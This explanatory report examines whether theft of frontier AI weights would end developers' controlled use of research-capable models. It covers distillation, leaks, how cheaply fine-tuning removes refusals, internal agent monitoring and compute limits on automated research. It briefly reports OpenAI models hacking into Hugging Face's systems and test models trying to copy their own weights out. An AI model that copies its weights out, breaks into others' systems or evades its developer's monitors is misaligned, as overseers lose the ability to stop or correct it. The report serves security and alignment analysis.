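# Theft of AI model weights and the end of controlled use of research-capable AI

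## The argument that theft would end controlled use

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Weight theft means copying the files without the developer's permission. The thief might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee.

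Some AI safety researchers think the theft of model weights would do more harm than the loss of a trade secret. Developers hope to use AI models under their own safeguards for alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, while the models are useful but not yet catastrophically dangerous. A thief would not have to keep those safeguards. The researchers argue that if a careless group could run the same models, the period of controlled use would end, however far the developer had got with alignment.

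### What a thief copies

A language model processes text by sending it through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Further training shapes how the model answers people, writes code and refuses certain requests. After that the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the finished model. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

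Nearly everything the model can do therefore lies in the weights. A thief also needs the code that sets out how the layers fit together, but that code is tiny by comparison. The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte, which fits on a disk from an electronics shop. (The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the trillion is only an illustration.)

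Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy of the finished model and does not have to train it. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft, and can do little if it does. The developer can cancel a stolen password or block a customer's account because both depend on its servers, but the thief can run the stolen weights without those servers. The thief can also duplicate the weights, keep them offline or pass them on.

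Running the copy takes time on chips with enough memory to hold the weights. For the one-terabyte model, a single server with eight recent data-centre chips would do. The thief needs computing only to generate output, because the model is already trained. By a standard approximation, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, while generating one token takes about 2 × N. (Where a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts just those.) The computing used for training would therefore be enough to generate about 3 × D tokens, or 60 trillion tokens for a model trained on 20 trillion.

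Running one copy of a stolen model to answer questions is cheap, but using it for research can be expensive because research takes many copies working for a long time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who works with coding agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000. A hundred people working at that rate would use about $255 million of inference in a year. A well-funded state could pay for that. A small criminal group probably could not, though it could still run the model on a modest scale.

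### The plan that depends on control

Controlled use means running a model only where its developer can set safeguards, monitor it, restrict access and switch it off. For example, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it made that month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which went to human reviewers. These figures come from Anthropic itself and don't show how much the monitors missed.

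This control is imperfect. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. The safeguards had failed, but OpenAI could still stop the training, which it could not do with a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

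The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* is the main statement of why this control matters for alignment. It starts from two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, people use AI they can safely run to improve what Carlsmith calls security factors: the ability to build more capable systems safely, to judge how risky a given step is, and to hold back when a step is too risky. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still moves at the speed of human researchers, Carlsmith expects developers to quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless they hold back a great deal. He regards automating alignment research as the most important use of AI in the second loop.

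The best time for this work is what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided that people can get them to do it. The systems must also have no option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures people have taken. A developer that can slow down only to a limited extent would do well to do so during this period, because each month it gains is a month of AI-assisted safety work.

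Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists. AI systems may become able to overpower people before they become very useful for safety, or progress may be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot almost immediately. Getting good alignment work out of the models may also be too hard, either because people cannot tell good work from bad or because a model with its own goals sabotages it. Other critics reject the plan outright. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that the plan gets the order wrong, since people would need aligned AI before they could trust AI to work on alignment. He also cites the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, who as of early 2024 thought that humans would first have to enhance their own intelligence. For anyone who holds these views, less would be lost if a theft ended controlled use,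 though the theft could still do harm in other ways.

The period of controlled use, when models are good enough to help with alignment research and still run only under their developers' control, is close to Carlsmith's sweet spot but not the same. Theft threatens this period through his second condition, that models not be too dangerous. That depends partly on the countermeasures around them, and a stolen copy has the same abilities with none of the developer's monitoring. Some countermeasures on Carlsmith's list would remain, such as better cybersecurity across the economy and watching for rogue AI activity, because they work wherever a model runs.

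Carlsmith's simplest diagrams also show a single developer. A commenter on the essay objected that each actor has its own limit on what it can run safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had noted this complication in an earlier essay and left it out for simplicity. It is central to theft, because a second actor would suddenly have the developer's level of capability, very likely without its ability to handle it. A developer that wanted to slow down would then have to account for someone who had the same model and didn't want to wait.

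### How close models are to doing research

The argument matters only once research-capable models exist, meaning models that can do a substantial part of AI research, alone or under human direction. Two companies published measures of this capability in September 2026, each using its own data.

Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the "leads" level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal messages and documents.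 Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to rate the work of AI is risky.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Help Net Security noted that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and one reason it gives is alignment, since such a system could also work on safety.

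An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Humans remained in control of the process. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that METR had found AI unable, so far, to make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted much of METR's report, which makes the findings harder to check.

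Research-capable models therefore existed by the autumn of 2026 under the weaker half of the definition, because they did a substantial part of the work under direction, though none did it alone. The speed-up at Anthropic came from unreleased models, so no customer has ever had access to the weights most useful for research.

Mint reports that in one sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI itself was driving. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research needs people more than chips. Still, a period of controlled use is only as valuable as the alignment work developers do during it, so a theft that ends the period can't take away more than the value of that work.

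### The four premises

The argument rests on four claims.

1. The weights alone give a thief most of the model's capability.
2. Some of the likely thieves would run the model without adequate care.
3. The developer's own alignment work can neither prevent this nor undo it.
4. Attackers can overcome the security around the weights before the period of controlled use would otherwise end.

Together, premises 1 to 3 are meant to show that a theft would end the period, while premise 4 is about how likely a theft is. The chance that theft ends the period is the chance of a theft in time multiplied by the chance that such a theft would end it, so a reader can accept the first three premises and still think the danger is small. The effect of a theft also depends on its date. The period would end anyway once models became too dangerous for the available safeguards, or once careless developers had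 built equally good models themselves, and a theft a month before that point would shorten the period by only a month.

If the period of controlled use is defined as the time in which such models run only under their developers' control, then it ends by definition when a thief runs a stolen copy. But the developer can keep working with its own copy, with every safeguard in place. The argument therefore needs the further claim that this work would no longer do much good, because the thief's use of the model would bring on a catastrophe or a race that leaves too little time. Most of the support for that claim has to come from premise 2.

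Jeffrey Ladish, the head of the research group Palisade Research and a former member of Anthropic's security team, defended versions of all but the first premise in a talk in February 2024. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he argues that getting useful work out of an AI system that may not be aligned requires a lot of caution. A group that feels enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to be that cautious, and may race to make the model more capable. This is a judgement about motives, and there is no known case to test it against. The argument can hold even if most thieves are careful, because it requires only one careless holder of the weights.

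An experiment supports premise 3. Ladish's group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Ladish said that Llama 2 was weak even by the standards of the time, but the reason for the result applies to other models too: refusals come from training, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. Better alignment of the model would not help against a thief who wants to undo it. The premise is therefore true of safeguards inside the model, but much less clearly true of other things alignment research can produce, such as tools for detecting dangerous AI activity, which would keep their value after a theft.

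On premise 4, Ladish guessed in 2024 that most developers were between levels 2 and 3 of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and that only level 5 would stop a determined leading state. This was an informed outsider's estimate, and it is now well over two years old.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. This is limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, most attacks by states go undetected, according to Ladish, who bases this on leaked US National Security Agency records in which most of the listed targets never appeared in any public report of a breach. Second, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research as late as February 2026, by the company's own measure, so for nearly all of the period without a confirmed theft there was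 no research-capable model to steal.

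## Weight theft compared with distillation, leaked methods and unauthorised access

News reports use the word "theft" for several events that leave the taker with very different things. In the strict sense, copying is weight theft only if it puts a complete, usable set of the weights on machines the developer does not control. An employee who takes the weights file home has stolen the weights, even if they were authorised to open it at work. A hacker who breaks into the developer's servers but only queries the model has not stolen them, nor has one who takes an encrypted file without the key.

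The table compares weight theft with five other events.

| Event | What the taker ends up with | Can the developer cut it off? | Do the safeguards stay in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An exact copy of the model | Only by finding the machines that run it | Monitoring and access rules vanish at once; trained refusals last until the thief trains them away |
| Public leak of weights | The same copy, for anyone who downloads it | No; takedown requests remove only some copies | As with weight theft |
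| A model copying itself out | A copy running where the model, or someone helping it, has put it | Only by finding the machines that run it | Monitoring and access rules vanish; trained refusals stay unless someone, or the model, changes them |
| Distillation | Text that the model wrote, and another model trained on it | Further queries, yes; text already collected, no | The new model has only the safeguards its own maker adds |
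| Theft of algorithmic insights | Knowledge of how to build better models | No | The builder of the new model decides |
| Use through stolen credentials | The model's answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, once the developer notices | Mostly, though some routes have fewer safeguards than others |

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher a great many questions, stores the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who distil someone else's model in breach of the terms of service.

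In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

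By September Anthropic had described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was Alibaba's, which involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A developer can therefore close individual accounts much more easily than it can shut out a determined customer.

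It can also make the answers less useful. Many of these campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer and which Anthropic now gives users only in summary. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report of the same name, describes how Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on Claude's transcripts. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic conceded that the defences were "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

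A distilled model has different weights from its teacher, and it has to be capable before distillation starts. MeriTalk reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Even a hundred billion tokens would be half a percent of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example, far too few to build a leading model from scratch. The distiller still has to do most of the training itself and pay for the chips.

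A distilled model does not inherit its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the transcripts used to train it contained little on those subjects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately strip out security protocols. Distillation resembles weight theft in this respect, but it produces a different and usually weaker model.

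Distillers can also copy only from models they can query. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, two powerful models it does not offer to the general public. It sells Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but runs behind broader filters. Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the filters spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. Someone who had stolen Fable's weights would have had Mythos 5, because the filters are not part of the weights. No distiller can query the unreleased models that speed up Anthropic's research the most.

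All these attributions to named companies come from Anthropic, which supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. The September advisory by the three agencies partly supports Anthropic's account. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. But Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the same data. How much the distillers gained is also unclear. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement.

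### Access without the weights

In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose workers judge model answers for Anthropic, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. An API key works as a password for programs that call a model. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had reached the weights.

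The company could act this fast because the model had never left servers it controlled. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it learned of the problem only from an outside tip, and that the model was running on that route without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Unauthorised users may therefore face fewer safeguards than paying customers, depending on how they get in.

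SiliconANGLE (2026) may describe the same incident. It cites a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for hacking. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The dates fit and both accounts involve contractors, but the other account attributes the access to a software flaw rather than a member's own login.

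Stolen access can do damage while it lasts. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Access can also help a rival's research without any distillation. Alibaba used its fraudulent Claude accounts to help build its training infrastructure and design new models, but this help ends when the accounts stop working.

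### Leaks, and models that copy themselves

Two leaks are the nearest public precedents for the loss of weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. At two bytes per weight, the largest model was about 130 gigabytes, small enough to download easily over an ordinary home connection.

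The other leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral did not insist on its removal, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

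In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, and one of the recipients, or someone close to them, passed them on. The leaks are good evidence that published weights cannot be recalled. But because nobody had to break into a data centre, they are little help in judging how hard it is to steal weights that a developer keeps on its own servers. Neither model was research-capable, so they are also little guide to what would follow the loss of one that is.

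A model could in principle use its access to the developer's systems to send its own weights elsewhere. It would have to rent, hack or be given a server that could run it. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems, found in 2024 that some models occasionally tried to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server, but the setting was artificial and the files were dummies. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in 2026 are not a case of this either, because OpenAI could still stop them.

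### Stealing the methods

A rival could also steal the knowledge of how to build such models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of this danger (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a new model design, a better way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a finished model more cheaply.

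Model weights are far larger than the insights used to build them. At about 3 kilobytes to a page, the one-terabyte model from the earlier example is as large as 300 million pages of text, while a valuable insight may fit on a single page. Weights can also stay on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's earlier work on weight security already requires this at its second level, which bans copies on laptops. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and slides, and in the heads of everyone who works with them. According to participants in the RAND study, some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on outgoing data could delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for a long time, but it would not stop insights from leaking in conversation.

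Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques such as bribery, wiretaps or exploiting an unpatched software flaw. Most of these also threaten weights. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, recruiting knowledge from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts judged how feasible each technique was for different attackers. They worried most about spies and careless talk, and thought even amateurs could use some techniques, such as finding exposed passwords. Their judgements come from a 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, and nobody has tested them against a count of real thefts.

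The study also sets out five insight security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of leading states at level 5. At level 2, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 divides that research into formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter, and adds software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company restricts employees' foreign travel, social media use and remote work. Level 5 would confine the most sensitive work to isolated, shielded buildings, possibly with living quarters on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the top compartments. This limit would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but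 disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the burden on research.

Some people think that methods matter more than weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting algorithmic secrets was perhaps the more urgent task, because the leading companies were then working out the methods that would produce human-level AI. He suggested that stealing these secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power.

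The RAND study cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times per year, so a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. For Aschenbrenner's figure to be right, a thief would have to gain at least two years' worth of methods it did not already have. That is possible if companies keep their best ideas secret, but much of the measured progress came from published work.

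Insights also keep their value for longer than a stolen model, because a better training method can improve each new generation of models, while the stolen model falls behind as its developer builds better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

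An insight is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. DeepSeek's models, for example, came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing, thanks at least in part to better methods. The company put the computing cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, but outside analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Other researchers may also discover the same idea independently, sometimes within weeks. Someone with stolen weights, by contrast, can start using the model at once and can learn some of the developer's methods by studying it.

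The answer also depends on whether the model can do AI research, because the weights of a model that can are also a means of producing new methods. Aschenbrenner accepted this. He worried most about theft of the weights of an automated AI researcher just before such systems would sharply accelerate AI progress. He ranked secrets above weights as of 2024, but his argument makes weights more important as models take over more of the research, which they had begun to do by the autumn of 2026.

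### Which events could end controlled use by themselves

A public leak of a research-capable model's weights would be the surest way to end controlled use, because the developer could not recall the copies and at least one of the many people able to run the model would almost certainly be careless. A private theft could have the same effect, depending on what the thief did with the model and whether poor security let someone else take it. If a model copied itself out of the developer's systems, the developer would also lose control of it, and possibly nobody else would control the copy either.

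Stolen credentials could not end controlled use by themselves, because the model stays on the developer's servers. But an intruder could use them to collect transcripts for distillation or to get deeper into the network, and either could lead to a more serious loss.

Distillation and stolen methods also leave the research model with its developer. They could still end the period of controlled use by helping a careless rival build an equally good model, though this would take longer than copying the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says in an aside, without a test to support it, that GLM 5.3, a Zhipu model whose weights anyone can download, is already as capable as Mythos 5. If GLM 5.3 also matched Mythos 5 in research ability, a model that good would already be outside its developer's control, and a theft of Mythos 5 would change much less.

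## What a thief could do with a stolen research model

The argument's first premise is that the weights alone give a thief most of the model's capability. This is plainly true for answering a single question, but to do research with the model, a thief also has to get past its refusals, run many copies of it, give them tools and test the ideas they produce.

### Why safeguards do not hold against someone with the weights

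The trained refusals are the only safeguards that a thief has to remove, and removing them can cost very little. In an early demonstration nicknamed BadLlama, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported spending less than $200 and using one chip. Afterwards the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its abilities on two tests of general performance. A follow-up, *Badllama 3* (2024), cut the cost for a newer model of the same size to below $2.50 and the time to 45 minutes. The same job had taken hundreds of chip-hours in 2022.

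Safety training is easy to undo because it changes so little in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that further training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the weights, and a little more training brings them back.

Researchers have since tried to make refusals that survive retraining, with little success so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which included published defences against tampering. They found at least one way to make each model comply with harmful requests without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and every model's most harmful result was above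 0.74. These models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, but the Llama experiments suggest the same holds at 70 billion.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of defences against hostile retraining. The inventors of these defences often claimed they could resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, but when other researchers tested them, the best held for only several hundred. Model developers seldom publish such tests, even when they plan to release the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have a published test of hostile retraining done before release.

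A more promising defence is to leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and a thief has nothing to recover. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, though it calls the techniques for open-weight models immature overall. Such filtering might stop a stolen model from helping with biological weapons, but it can't stop the model from helping with AI research, because the developer wants it to be good at that.

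A thief could also use a stolen copy to find ways around the safeguards on the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their providers watch for it. A thief with an exact copy would not need a similar model, and could test attacks in private before trying them on the developer's public service.

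### What the thief still lacks

Running a large model for many users at once takes software that spreads it over dozens of chips. Free programs do this for published models, but a thief may have to modify them for a model with an unpublished design. Running the model inefficiently is expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that an idealised calculation of a model's speed gave, on average, about five times the speed measured on real machines. The gap was smaller in the largest and busiest set-ups. One common speed-up uses a small helper model to draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. If the helper is a separate file rather than part of the main model, the thief would also have to steal or rebuild it.

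To do research, the model also needs tools for running code, keeping notes and sharing work between copies. The stolen model could write much of this software itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but even a much smaller saving of time would help a thief with few programmers.

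The thief doesn't need the training data to run the model, but building a successor would require a new collection of text, practice tasks and ways of grading the answers. The model can generate some of this material, especially for coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

People who know the model may be the hardest thing for a thief to replace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. People at Anthropic still did or closely directed most of this work in August 2026, and a thief gets the model without them. An established AI company could probably use its own staff instead, but a group that had never trained large models would struggle to tell good research results from bad ones.

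### How many copies could run at once

The remaining shortage is computing power. A simple formula gives the number of copies that a thief could keep working in parallel:

workers = accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per worker

A thief with 10,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work) could run 200,000 workers, where a worker is one stream of text from the model. This assumes that each accelerator produces 1,000 tokens per second and each worker runs at 50 tokens per second (10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000). On the same assumptions, a criminal group with 100 accelerators could run 2,000 workers.

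We can check this against Epoch AI's published estimate of how many tokens 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. The total depends heavily on how much text the model has to draw on as it writes, because it must read the stored data for all of that text from memory to produce each new token. The table divides Epoch AI's totals by the number of chips and applies the formula, still assuming 50 tokens per second per worker.

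| Text in view per request | Tokens per second per accelerator | Workers on 10,000 accelerators | Workers on 100 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 1,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 tokens | about 5,900 | about 1,180,000 | about 11,800 |
| 25,000 tokens | about 1,800 | about 360,000 | about 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 150 | about 30,000 | about 300 |

Coding agents typically have about 25,000 tokens in context, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. The assumed 1,000 tokens per second is therefore reasonable for ordinary agent work but about seven times too high for long research tasks. A leading model may also cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as the price for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run,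 and the estimate of 200,000 workers falls to about 53,000. The assumed speed per worker is better supported, since commercial services deliver roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second.

On the first row's assumptions, the thief would have nearly seven times as many agents as Anthropic's roughly 30,000, and on the last row's, about the same number. But the two counts don't measure quite the same thing. Going by the monitor's total for August, each of Anthropic's agents took an action about once every 80 seconds and probably spent some of that time waiting for programs to finish, while the workers in the formula write continuously. If a thief's agents also spent part of their time waiting, the same chips could support more of them.

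The number of human researchers these workers could match is much more uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, give or take a factor of ten. A worker running continuously at 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, equivalent to nearly nine days of a researcher's work. The 200,000 workers would then match about 1.7 million researchers, with a range of 170,000 to 17 million.

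Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* used a similar method in October 2025 and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It warned that such numbers cover only tasks the models can already do. If a model cannot choose a good research question, running a million copies will not change that, and the copies are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

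### Why more copies may not mean faster research

Ideas for improving AI usually have to be tested, and the tests use chips that could otherwise run AI workers. Suppose a developer trains its largest model on 100,000 accelerators for three months. A thief with 10,000 would need 30 months to repeat the run, with no chips left for anything else. Experiments a thousandth of that size are more practical. If the thief used half the chips for workers and half for experiments, 100,000 workers would share about 200 such experiments a year. They could run about 200,000 a year if each were a millionth the size of the full training run.

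Whether research labour alone can speed up AI development therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, for instance by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the supply of computing limits how fast development can go, however much labour is added.

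Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the most direct attempt to measure it. In their model the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is computing for research, L is research labour by people and AI together, and F combines the two according to the elasticity. The exponent φ describes whether new improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, λ accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can accelerate without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to make progress accelerate without limit.

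Researchers used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured raw computing, which means that labour can replace computing easily. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the largest models of the day, it was about zero, so extra labour would add nothing without more experiments.

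The split arose because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if nothing could replace them.

The data are weak. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. That estimate is still the best quantitative support for the sceptics, even though the same paper contains the opposite result.

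The best opposing argument comes from Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI provides more research labour, but each further advance also takes more labour to find. If r is above 1, the first effect is larger and progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill had estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

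The calculation assumes full automation and ignores any limits from computing or data. The estimates of r are also imprecise. In two of the three branches, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would fade. The estimates also come from years in which computing grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research labour may have come from the added computing.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on computing mixed, and accept that software alone would not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models. They doubt that experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it.

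*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites growth in AI research effort of at least 25-fold a year as another reason to expect fast progress. That figure is the product of a tenfold yearly gain from training better models and a 2.5-fold gain from having more chips to run them. A thief would get one model and no chips, and so would have to supply both kinds of growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing for experiments and computing for training as possible bottlenecks. Most thieves would have less of all three than the developer they stole from, so if computing does limit automated research, it would limit the thieves first.

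Some useful research needs few chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine agents. In 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The task had a clear measure of success, which suits agents well. A thief could expect similar results on other small problems of this kind, including ways to make the stolen model more useful.

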